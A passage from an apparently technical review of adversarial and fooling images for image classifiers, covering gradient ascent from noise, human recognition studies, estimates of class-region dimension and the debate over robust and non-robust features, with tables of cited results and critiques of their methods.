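The budget at which this begins depends on the picture, the classes and where the change falls, so no formula gives it. An evaluator who wants to use a large budget can ask people to label a sample of the altered pictures. If their labels often match the network's, accuracy at that budget no longer measures robustness.

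## Making fooling images from noise

To make a fooling image, the targeted method starts from a seed image that shows nothing, such as random noise or a plain colour.

### The loop and its limits

The loop uses the targeted L2 update described earlier, but starts from the seed instead of the photograph and measures the budget from the seed. It maximises $\log P_t$, the log probability of the target class $t$. Researchers who make fooling images often leave out the projection, so that the pixel range is the only limit, and stop once $P_t$ passes a threshold. In a network with two classes, the target's score leads by 2.2 points at 90% confidence, 4.6 at 99% and 9.2 at 99.99%. In the earlier example of a standard network whose scores shifted by 50 points per unit of L2 length, going from 90% to 99.99% takes a further L2 change of only 0.14.

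The L2 budget that keeps a photograph recognisable also keeps a noise seed looking like noise. Uniform noise, in which every pixel value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, has a standard deviation of 0.29. Its L2 distance from mid-grey is therefore about 16 for a CIFAR-10 image and 112 for a 224 × 224 colour image. The usual budgets of 0.5 and 3 are about 3% of these distances, so the result would look like the same static. Without a budget, the loop could turn the noise into a real picture of the target, and the network's label would then be right.

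Whether this happens depends on the network. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how far gradient ascent moved uniform noise before CIFAR-10 networks gave the target class a probability above 90%. The average squared distance was close to zero for standard networks and rose to about 600 for some robust ones. Two unrelated noise images have an average squared distance of 512, so on those robust networks the final image was, on average, further from its starting noise than another random image would be. On a standard network, a run with a small L2 budget should therefore give nearly the same image as a run limited only by the valid pixel range. On a highly robust network, the same budget would be far too small for the run to succeed, and without the budget some of the images become recognisable.

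### Evolution and gradient ascent

Nguyen and colleagues made the best-known early fooling images without gradients, using an evolutionary algorithm that stores the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. In each round, the algorithm picks one of these images, changes it at random, and passes the result to the network. If the new image scores higher for any class than that class's stored image, it replaces the stored image.

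The algorithm represented images in two ways. In the direct encoding, each pixel value starts as uniform noise and mutates independently, and the results look like television static. In the indirect encoding, a small network called a CPPN (compositional pattern-producing network) computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates. Mutations alter the network, so they affect many pixels together and tend to produce stripes, symmetry and repeated shapes.

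| Dataset and encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| MNIST, CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| ImageNet, direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet, CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

For comparison, the same ImageNet network, a version of AlexNet, had a median confidence of 60.3% on real validation photographs and 86.7% on those it classified correctly. The direct encoding did reach 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000 classes.

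Its failure on the other classes was due more to the search than to the network. When Nguyen and colleagues switched to gradient ascent, which can also set each pixel freely, they obtained mostly unrecognisable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. These runs started from the average ImageNet picture, which is close to plain grey, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one brightness level. Even this small amount of noise made repeated runs for one class produce different final images.

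They also tried a softer limit, multiplying the difference between the image and the average picture by $1 - \gamma$ after each step, with $\gamma = 0.01$. If every step has length $\alpha$ and points the same way, the difference stops growing at about $\alpha/\gamma$, or a hundred step lengths, so the shrinking acts like an elastic L2 budget around the grey seed. The average confidence was 98.6%, and the images were easier to recognise. Adding a slight blur at every step made some of them clearer still, but many classes then never reached 99%. The images are therefore legible partly because the experimenters favoured smooth, moderate images, which the network does not require.

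The CPPN images often make sense once one knows the label. The "starfish" has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the repeated elements from such images, confidence usually fell a little. A second network with the same architecture but different initial weights gave 64% of the ImageNet fooling images the same label as the first. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different architectures, the figure was about 20%.

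Adding the images to the training data under a new "fooling" class gave mixed results. On MNIST, fifteen rounds of retraining did not help, and the images evolved in the last round still had a median confidence of 99.15%. On ImageNet, one round cut the median from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable CPPN pictures, which people had bred on a website, into the fooling class. It had apparently learnt to detect the style of one image generator, and the experiment does not show that it would resist gradient ascent.

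Nguyen and colleagues suspected that fooling images work because a classifier divides the whole space of images among its classes, and the region it gives a class can be far larger than the part where the training pictures lie. A model that also estimated how probable an image is could lower its confidence in improbable ones.

### Which seed works best

The starting image hardly affects how often the method fools the network that supplies the gradients. In *Fooling Examples*, Zhang, Chen and Qian (2023) started from Gaussian noise, uniform noise, plain white and plain black, and targeted 1,000 ImageNet labels on each of four networks. Their method succeeded in 94 to 99% of cases for every starting image.

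The method is a targeted form of the sign-step BIM, with an L∞ budget of 32 brightness levels around the seed and 300 steps of 2 levels. On a 224 × 224 picture, this budget allows an L2 change of up to 49, about sixteen times the usual L2 budget. To help the images fool other networks, Zhang and colleagues added momentum, randomly resized and padded the image before computing each gradient, and blurred the gradient. They also maximised the target's raw score instead of using the cross-entropy, which worked as well on the source network but transferred less well.

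The seed strongly affects how often the images fool a network that wasn't used to make them. In the table, the first column of results gives the success rate on ResNet-50 for images made with that network alone. For the other two columns, the images were made using gradients from three networks together and tested on the fourth, and the figures are averages over the four possible choices of test network.

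| Seed | ResNet-50, full method | Unseen network, plain gradient ascent | Unseen network, full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 99.0% | 2.9% | 47.5% |
| Uniform noise | 98.7% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Plain white | 95.9% | 7.7% | 43.4% |
| Plain black | 99.0% | 39.0% | 64.8% |

Plain gradient ascent from black transferred better than the full method from uniform noise. Google's commercial image-recognition service showed a similar pattern, returning a label close to the target for 63.4% of images made from black and 51.2% of those made from white, but only 0.2% of those made from uniform noise.

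A likely explanation is contrast. Uniform noise varies by about 74 brightness levels around its mean, and the attack can add at most 32, so another network has to detect a faint pattern in stronger noise, which a plain background doesn't have. Contrast may also explain the gap between the two kinds of noise if the Gaussian noise was weaker, but Zhang and colleagues do not give its standard deviation. They also did not test plain grey. Nguyen and colleagues came closest by running gradient ascent from the average picture. This worked on the source network, but they do not give a transfer rate.

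Zhang and colleagues judged by eye that people could not recognise their images, but did not test this. This leaves some doubt, especially about the images made from plain seeds, because a blurred pattern of up to 32 levels on black is visible. The Google service identified one such image as a hammer with a confidence of 0.81.

### A budget turned inside out

One can also reach an unrecognisable but confidently labelled image from a photograph, by keeping the label and forcing the picture to change. Ali Borji proposed this in 2022 and tested it further in a follow-up. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, states the task as

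$$\min_{x'} L(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_2 \ge \varepsilon$$

where $y$ is the correct class of the photograph $x$. The budget has become a minimum. The projection now acts on images that are too close to the original, and replaces their total change $\delta$ by

$$\delta \cdot \max\!\left(1,\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\|\delta\|_2}\right)$$

In the first step, the projection stretches a small move along the gradient to length $\varepsilon$, which puts the picture at the required distance. The remaining steps, 60 in total in the main tests, restore or strengthen the label. The order of operations matters more than in the ordinary method, because the published formula clips to the pixel range before projecting, and projecting outwards can push values out of range again.

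On CIFAR-10, the attacked ResNet-18 still gave the correct label with a confidence close to 1 at every distance up to 16, while the objects turned into coloured noise. Five people and a second network, VGG-11, classified the same kind of images, along with photographs to which Borji added Gaussian noise of equal L2 length. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| L2 distance | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
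|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked network | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| People, attacked images | 85 | 88 | 63 | 37 | 8 |
| People, Gaussian noise | 85 | 81 | 50 | 44 | 5 |
| Second network, attacked images | 93 | 96.5 | 80 | 64 | 48.5 |
| Second network, Gaussian noise | 93 | 54 | 20 | 15 | 14.5 |

The results for people rest on very few answers, with only 12 for attacked images at the largest distance. Still, people seem to stop recognising the object at about the same rate in both conditions, so the size of the change alone may make the images unrecognisable, while the gradient keeps the network's label in place. Borji treats the second network as a stand-in for people and concludes from its results that the structure of the change matters too. But the network is a poor stand-in at a distance of 16, where the comparison matters most, because it was right on nearly half of the attacked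 images and people were right on 8%.

The images are specific to the network used to make them. VGG-16 kept the right label on only 10% of the images made with ResNet-152 from ImageNet photographs, and Borji cites a 2025 study by Nie and colleagues with transfer rates below 5%. Detectors that rely on the network's confidence flagged none of the CIFAR-10 images. A detector that measured how far the network's internal activations lay from those of ordinary pictures flagged all of them. When the attack included a small penalty on that distance, this detector flagged none of the images, and the attack still succeeded.

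Adversarial training did not reduce the success rate either. It stayed at 100% on a network with 45% accuracy under ordinary attack. Borji concludes that the two kinds of robustness are unrelated. But an attack counts as successful whenever the label survives a large change to the image, so a robust network would be scored as failing completely even if the attack turned photographs of dogs into clearer pictures of other dogs. To support the claim, people would need to look at the images made with the robust network.

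### Can people guess the label?

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether images that fool machines are unrecognisable to people. They ran eight experiments, most with about 200 people recruited online. They told participants that a machine had given the images surprising labels and, in all but one experiment, asked them to guess the labels. Four experiments used 48 CPPN images from Nguyen's group, and a fifth used eight of the group's static images. The other three used altered digits, photographs and 3D objects. In every experiment, more than 80% of the participants agreed with the machine more often than expected by chance.

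Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, pointed out that this way of counting hides how often people agreed. With 48 labels and 48 images, a blind guesser gets one right on average, and anyone with two right counted as agreeing with the machine. Half of those with exactly one right counted as well. By this rule, 45% of a group of blindfolded people would agree with the machine. Average agreement for the fooling images looks quite different:

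| Task | People above chance | Average agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Machine's label among 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| "What is this?", 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Matching a label to one of eight static images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |

People's labels show real but modest agreement with the machine's. None of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels matched the machine on even half the images. A few images account for much of the agreement, including one that looks like a chain-link fence. Agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 images.

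People's agreement with the network also depends on the wrong answers they are offered. Dujmović and colleagues showed people ten of the images with four labels each. Agreement was 49.8% when the alternatives were random and 28.5% when they shared an obvious feature with the image, while guessing would give 25%. For instance, an orange curve that the network labels "volcano" came with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People seem to use colours and simple shapes to rule out labels, while the network picks one class from a thousand with over 99% confidence.

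Zhou and Firestone anticipated part of this objection. They doubt that their participants truly recognised most of the images, and compare the task to seeing a dog in a cloud. A person can say that a cloud looks like a dog but isn't one, whereas a classifier has to choose a label. This is a fair account of the CPPN images, and would also explain why agreement depends so heavily on the alternatives.

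The result most relevant to BIM comes from Dujmović and colleagues, who started from random pixels and applied an iterative gradient attack until AlexNet or ResNet-18 assigned the target class with more than 99% confidence. Two hundred people saw three of these images at a time, along with five photographs of the target, and chose which of the three contained it. They did no better than chance for either network, and agreement was not significantly above chance for any single image.

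The static images in the earlier study gave agreement well above chance in a similar task, so how the static is made seems to matter. Nguyen's group had averaged the network's confidence over ten cropped and mirrored versions of each evolved image. A pattern that depends on exact pixel positions would not score well on this average. Zhou and Firestone looked closely at the images and noticed a small, often central "object", which a gradient attack on a single fixed image does not require.

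Dujmović and colleagues tested whether people can recognise anything in images that fool many networks. They chose 20 evolved images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. People agreed with the networks well above chance when the alternative labels were random, but slightly below chance when the alternatives were plausible. The second result is weaker evidence of a difference between people and networks than it seems, because one of the researchers had first removed images that looked like genuine examples of their class, and people and networks would agree most on those.

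### How many directions lead to "cat"?

Fooling images are easy to find from almost any start, which suggests that a network classifies a vast range of images as "cat". To try to measure this range, Salvatore and colleagues defined a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as the set of all valid images to which it gives that class a probability above 90%. They sampled this set by starting from uniform noise, following the gradient of the class's log probability, clipping to the pixel range after each step, and stopping at the 90% threshold. They set no budget and did not normalise the gradient. Their main CIFAR-10 estimates used up to a million such images.

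Strictly speaking, this set has all 3,072 dimensions for every network, because a small enough change in any direction leaves the probability above 90%. The main measure, the participation ratio, describes how evenly a sample of images spreads over the available directions:

$$d_{\text{PR}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the sample along the $j$-th principal direction. If the variance is equal in ten directions and zero elsewhere, the ratio is 10. A second measure uses the distances from each image to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In many dimensions these two distances are almost equal, and the closer the ratio between them is to 1, the higher the estimate. With a feasible number of images, this second method gives only a lower bound.

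For a standard WideResNet with 94.78% accuracy on clean pictures, the network's images had a participation ratio of about 3,060 in every CIFAR-10 class, compared with about 10 for the real photographs. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network's images and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, with a threshold of 80%, the ratio for a standard ResNet-50 was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

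Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. They raised the similarity between the image and a caption such as "a photo of a bedroom" to 0.6, whereas real photographs reach only about 0.3 for short captions and white noise reaches 0.25. All the images looked like noise. The ratio was over 135,000. A control caption of random letters, "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg", gave practically the same value, so the ratio does not depend on the caption having a meaning.

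They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, trained for different degrees of L∞ robustness. More robust networks tended to have lower ratios, averaging about 250 for the most robust. Ratios also varied widely between classes within a network. In one network with 43.2% accuracy under attack, they ranged from 1,397 to 3,016. In a network with 71.1% accuracy under attack, the lowest was 80, for deer. The distance from the noise seed to the finished image rose as the ratio fell.

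Salvatore and colleagues offer this as an explanation of adversarial images. If the region for "cat" extends in nearly every direction, every picture of a dog must have a "cat" close by. In a simplified model they replace the region by an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions in a space of $D$. Each missing dimension adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance from a random image, which gives a total of

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\!\left(0,\; \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right)^2$$

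where $R$ is the ellipsoid's typical radius. In their simulation for CIFAR-10, the squared distance fell from about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all 3,072. They conclude that no network will resist attack fully until its regions are as low-dimensional as human concepts.

### What the estimate owes to the starting noise

Uniform noise varies equally in all directions before gradient ascent begins. If the ascent adds the same faint pattern to a million noise images, their variance in each direction stays the same, and so does their participation ratio. The ratio for a standard network's fooling images could therefore come almost entirely from the starting noise.

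The reported values are close to those expected for pure noise. A finite sample of noise looks slightly uneven by chance, so $N$ images of pure noise have a ratio of about $D/(1 + D/N)$. For a million images, this is 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 130,800 for 224 × 224 colour images. The reported values are about 3,060 for the WideResNet and over 130,000 for ResNet-50, with CLIP slightly higher. For the neighbour method, a rough calculation from the spread of distances between random images gives about 480 and 3,500 for pure noise, close to the reported lower bounds of about 500 for the WideResNet and 3,450 for full-size CLIP.

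Starting from photographs instead of noise would probably give a very different answer. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, CIFAR-10 photographs have a total variance of 192. A small change is enough to make a standard network classify one of them as a cat, and a change of length 1 has a squared length of only 1, so it would hardly affect the spread. A million photographs of other objects, each altered just enough to be classified as a cat, would therefore have about the same ratio as the originals, perhaps around 10. They would belong to the same region of "cat" images as the altered noise.

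Salvatore and colleagues do not control for this. They repeated the procedure starting from natural images but report only the distances, which were slightly shorter than those from noise and closely correlated with them. They do not report the dimension for images made from another seed or for the raw noise. The caption of random letters rules out an effect of the caption's meaning, but a ratio inherited from the seeds would also be the same for every caption.

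The robust networks provide a partial check. Their images started from the same kind of noise and ended with much lower ratios, so the seeds alone cannot explain the difference. But a low ratio does not mean that the noise has gone. Suppose all of it survives, with its total variance of 256, and the ascent adds a variance of 60 spread over ten directions. The ratio drops from 3,072 to 255, about the value for the most robust networks, although noise still makes up four fifths of the variance.

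This also weakens the link between dimension and distance. The further a run has to move, the more it can overwrite the noise, so a longer distance and a lower ratio tend to occur together regardless of the region's shape. The two measurements come from the same kind of run and are not independent tests of the theory.

Gradient ascent can make a standard network label a noise image "cat" while leaving nearly all the static in place, so the region of images the network labels "cat" comes close to almost every noise image. If the network labelled only images close to real photographs of cats this way, gradient ascent would have to remove the static to succeed.

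That does not mean the region fills most of image space, as Salvatore and colleagues suggest. Suppose a class's region is everything beyond a flat boundary that lies 2 from mid-grey, in a direction that involves many pixels. The standard deviation of noise along that direction is only 0.29, so nearly every noise image lies between 1 and 3 from the boundary, and gradient ascent from noise would give a ratio close to the maximum. Yet only about two in a trillion random images would fall inside the region.

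## What the images show about standard networks

The changes that BIM makes to a photograph look like faint static. They could be accidents of one network's weights, unrelated to the class that the network reports, or they could contain patterns that occur in real pictures of that class but that people do not notice. Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial images made for one network also mislead others, which suggests the second explanation. A more direct test is to train a new network only on adversarial images, with the wrong labels, and see whether it can classify ordinary photographs.

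### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, carried out this test and supplied the vocabulary for discussing it. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. A measure of how furry a picture looks would be a feature, and so would a weighted sum of pixels. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

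$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after the worst change that the budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but makes the left side of the second negative. It helps to classify ordinary images, but an attacker can alter those images so that it indicates the wrong label.

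A small example, based on the bell-shaped classes that Ilyas and colleagues analyse mathematically, shows why a classifier would use such a feature. Suppose each image consists of two numbers. They average (1, 0.1) in one class and (−1, −0.1) in the other, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Both numbers are equally informative, since each average lies one standard deviation from zero. The most accurate classifier divides each average by its variance to get the weights, so its score is

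$$s = x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

This classifier is right 92% of the time, while one that used only the first number would be right 84% of the time. Using the second number also makes the classifier easier to attack. The average image (1, 0.1) would be 1 away from the boundary if the classifier used only the first number, but it is 0.2 away when the classifier uses both. An L2 attack with a budget of 0.25 moves the image to (0.975, −0.149). The first number has hardly changed, but the second is now a typical value for the other class.

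For features that are weighted sums of pixels, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derives a formula for what an L2 attack leaves of their usefulness:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_2}{\sigma_a}$$

Here $a$ is the list of weights and $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of the weighted sum over all images. Both numbers in the example have a usefulness of 0.71. Under a budget of 0.25, the usefulness of the first falls to 0.53 and that of the second to −1.06. A feature is fragile if images vary little along its direction. Tanay and Griffin expected boundaries to tilt in this kind of direction too.

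Goh looked for fragile features in CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs, using the directions along which the pictures vary independently. Fine-grained patterns were less robust and less useful than coarse ones, and no single direction was both clearly useful and fragile. But adding up many weak features can produce one that is both. A hundred uncorrelated features, each with a usefulness of 0.05, combine into one with a usefulness of 0.5. If they are all equally fragile, the combination is as fragile as each of them.

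Goh also found a flaw in the definition. Mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one gives a feature that counts as both useful and non-robust, even though its fragile part doesn't predict the class. If networks relied on such mixtures, adversarial changes would alter only the useless part and would carry no information about the target. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows this but argue that their experiments rule it out.

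### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues trained a standard network on CIFAR-10. For each training picture, they chose a target class, ran targeted L2 PGD with a budget of 0.5 and 100 steps of size 0.1, and saved the altered picture with the target as its label. A picture that people would still recognise as a dog might now have the label "frog". They then trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary test photographs with their true labels.

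The training set had two versions. One gave each image a random target class. The other always used the next class in the list as the target, so every cat was labelled "deer" and every dog "frog". A repeat of the experiment used Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, with a budget of 3.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
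|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret than the Restricted ImageNet ones, because random guessing gives 10% accuracy. Restricted ImageNet covers 203 of the original classes, and 118 of them are dogs. Unless the test set was balanced, a network that always answered "dog" would be right 58% of the time, although neither version of the altered training set would teach it to do that.

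The effect also appears on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of test pictures for the same classes, where accuracy was 55% with random targets and 44% with fixed ones. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones.

### Why the result points to real patterns

In the fixed-target set, the pictures of dogs have the label "frog". A network that learnt from the visible content of the set would call real dogs "frog" and real frogs "horse", the next class after frogs, and would get almost every ordinary test picture wrong. To classify a real frog correctly, the new network must have learnt to connect the label "frog" with something that occurs in untouched photographs of frogs. Only the change PGD made to the training pictures could have taught it this connection.

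If the changes had only exploited accidents of the first network, the new network could still have learnt to detect them, but this would not have helped it on the test set, because the changes would not occur in real photographs of frogs. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) distinguish a world where adversarial images exploit a feature that does not generalise from one where they reverse a feature that does. The accuracy of 43.7% is strong evidence that the second description fits many PGD images.

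The result also answers Goh's worry about mixtures. With fixed targets, an attack on a mixture would change its useless part but leave its robust part associated with the original class. The new network would then learn the shifted labels and fail on the real ones.

As a control, Ilyas and colleagues also used a robust network to alter the pictures. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results. For the last column, they shifted every test label to the next class, so a network scores well on these labels if it has learnt from the visible content of the fixed-target set.

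| Network used to alter the pictures | Random targets, true test labels | Fixed targets, true test labels | Fixed targets, shifted test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.3% | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Robust | 25.2% | 5.8% | 65.5% |

A small L2 change rarely makes a robust network predict the target class, so pictures altered using a robust network contain few fragile patterns of that class. The new network trained on these pictures learnt the shifted labels from the visible content. When trained on pictures altered using a standard network, it gave the true label more than twice as often as the shifted one, so the faint patterns influenced training more than the visible object did. About 40% of its answers matched neither label, which suggests that the patterns and the visible object often interfered with each other.

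The same idea can explain why adversarial images transfer. If different networks learn the same fragile patterns from the data, a change that adds such a pattern will mislead all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on the fixed-target pictures. Architectures that scored higher on ordinary test images after this training were also more vulnerable to adversarial images made using the first network.

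### Leakage from robust features

With random targets, a network might learn from small shifts in visible, robust features rather than from fragile ones. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. With random labels, the average agreement between the feature and the label would be 0, but the attack moves the feature by 0.1 towards each picture's new label, which raises the average to 0.1. A network that learns from this small, consistent shift can learn what separates real cats from real dogs without using any fragile feature.

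*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured how much this could contribute. Goh took the ten linear features of a linear classifier that was provably robust to L2 changes of 0.25, and trained a new linear classifier on the altered pictures using only those features. With random targets, it reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. This is a substantial part of the 63.3% that Ilyas and colleagues reported, and it is only a lower bound, because a deep network could have found robust features that a linear one cannot. A new network trained on pictures altered using a robust network reached 25.2%, which also fits this explanation.

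With fixed targets, Goh's classifier got only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. This is because the attack changes the feature too little. In the example, if cats are labelled "dog" and dogs "cat", the feature's agreement with the label starts at −1 and the attack raises it only to −0.9, so the feature still points to the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues say this was one reason they made the fixed-target set. Leakage therefore weakens the random-target result considerably but does not account for the 43.7% with fixed targets.

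### Is the new network copying the old one?

The altered pictures also contain information about the network used to make them. Eric Wallace argued in 2019 that the new network may be learning from the old one, much as a small network can learn by matching a large one's outputs. In his experiments, networks also learnt from other wrongly labelled data. One learnt to recognise handwritten digits from pictures of clothes.

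Engstrom and colleagues reply that the new network cannot be copying weights, because the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures. They accept that it may be copying features, which they say is their own hypothesis. If the first network's features did not work on real photographs, a network that copied them would not work either. They suggest that Wallace's results have a similar cause. If a network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse on grass "frog", and a new network trained on this label will also learn to associate green with frogs.

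This is a good answer to the claim that the result is an artefact, but copying limits what the experiment shows. The new network can learn only patterns that the old one used, so its accuracy measures what PGD can extract from a particular network, not how much fragile information the photographs contain.

### Adversarial images without useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that adversarial images need not contain features that other networks can use. He changed the attack so that it would mislead one network $f$ but not ten others, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, with the same architecture and different initial weights. Instead of only lowering the target's loss, his method minimises

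$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

where $t$ is the target class and $y$ the correct one. The second term has little effect as long as the ten networks still recognise the picture. If a change starts to mislead them as well, this term pushes back. The changes that remain are mostly those that affect $f$ alone.

The L2 tests on CIFAR-10 used a budget of 2.5 and ten steps of 0.5. They measured how often an image also misled a newly trained network into choosing the same target. The fixed-target experiment was then repeated.

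| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's method |
|---|---|---|
| Misleads the attacked network | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Misleads a newly trained network | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| Accuracy after training on the images, true test labels | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| Accuracy after training on the images, shifted test labels | 27.3% | 70.8% |

A network trained on the new images learnt almost entirely from their visible content, as if they were mislabelled photographs. Crawford and colleagues made similar sets and got 7.8% with fixed targets and 11.3% with random ones, which is close to guessing. Both kinds of adversarial image therefore exist, and which kind an attacker finds depends on the method. Nakkiran's L2 tests used five times the budget of Ilyas and colleagues, so these figures do not show how easy it would be to find such images within the smaller budget of 0.5.

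Nakkiran also built a problem that contains no fragile patterns. Each picture is all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% have the wrong label. With pixel values of −1 for black and 1 for white, a simple linear classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01 then reversed its answer on almost every test picture. To fit a few white pictures labelled "black", the network has to change its output sharply over short distances, which makes it fragile everywhere. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

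Nakkiran also considers the definition of non-robust features empty. For every robust feature, one can construct a fragile one that gives the same values on all real data, so every dataset contains "non-robust features" in this sense. This is a fair criticism of the definition, but it does not undermine the fixed-target experiment, because a new network would not learn to recognise real frogs from a fragile feature constructed this way.

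Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial images come from useful features. They argued that removing the accidents would not eliminate adversarial images, because the useful fragile features would remain. They also noted that Nakkiran's images support the link between transfer and learning, because the images do not mislead other networks and other networks learn nothing useful from them.

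Nakkiran points out a practical consequence of the fixed-target result. If someone pushes every dog picture in a training set slightly towards "frog" but keeps the correct label, "dog", a network may learn that the faint frog pattern means "dog" and give that label to real frogs. Because the labels are symmetric, doing this to all of CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5 should make the network confuse classes in this way on 43.7% of test pictures.

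### How common is each kind?

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how often ordinary PGD finds each kind of image. They call an image an adversarial bug if its change does not add or remove a feature of the data. To detect bugs, they trained four more networks with the same architecture and training procedure as the attacked one but different random seeds. They averaged the class probabilities of these four networks, once for the original picture and once for the altered one, and computed

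$$\frac{\text{distance between the two lists of probabilities}}{\text{average distance for ordinary pictures of the two classes}}$$

The distance is Jensen–Shannon, which is zero when the lists are identical. A ratio near 1 means the four networks respond to the altered picture much as they would to a real picture of the new class, while a ratio near 0 means the change affects only the attacked network.

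Their tests used 100-step targeted L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of successful adversarial images with a ratio below 0.1. The last two columns are for a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly.

| Budget, in levels | Standard training: accuracy | Share below 0.1 | SAM: accuracy | Share below 0.1 |
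|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

On the standard network, the smallest budget produced mostly bugs, and the largest produced almost none. This makes sense if the nearest part of a boundary is often an irregular bulge specific to one network, while patterns shared by all networks need a somewhat larger change. Once the budget is large enough to produce these shared patterns, they seem to dominate the gradient. Adversarially trained networks showed the same trend at larger budgets. The share below 0.1 fell from 36.6% at 8 levels to 3.5% at 32.

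SAM reduced the share of bugs at small budgets but did not make the features themselves more robust. Crawford and colleagues also searched for the smallest change that altered the features shared by the other networks. The average L2 length of this change was 0.38 with either standard training or SAM, and 1.61 with adversarial training. The budget of 0.5 in the relabelling experiment was therefore large enough to alter such features in a typical picture, which fits what Ilyas and colleagues found.

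The two kinds of image also react differently to small disturbances. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes to images made with a budget of 16 levels. Ordinary PGD images kept their target label in 95.1% of cases. Images made with Nakkiran's method kept it in only 3.9%, and 85.7% returned to the correct label.

The ratio measures whether other networks share a weakness, which is not quite the same as whether the weakness comes from the data. If only one of the five networks had learnt a real but faint pattern of frogs, an attack that used it would count as a bug. Networks trained in the same way on the same pictures might also share a mistake. Crawford and colleagues accept that there is no sharp line between the two kinds, and the percentages depend on the chosen threshold. The decline with budget is so steep, though, that a different threshold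 would hardly change the overall result. The main tests used L∞, so it remains open whether the shares are similar for L2 attacks.

### Are the features useful outside classification?

Ilyas and colleagues also made training sets by another route, which later critics used. They took a picture $x$ and searched for a picture $x_r$ that produced nearly the same activations in the last layer before the class scores:

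$$\min_{x_r} \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$$

Here $g$ gives the list of activations. The search took normalised gradient steps, starting from an unrelated training picture or from noise, with no limit on the total change. Each resulting image kept the label of $x$. The search was run once with a standard network and once with a robust one, and new networks were then trained on the resulting images in the ordinary way. The last two columns give accuracy under L2 attack.

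| Training pictures | Ordinary test pictures | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Standard network, from photographs | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Standard network, from noise | 45.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
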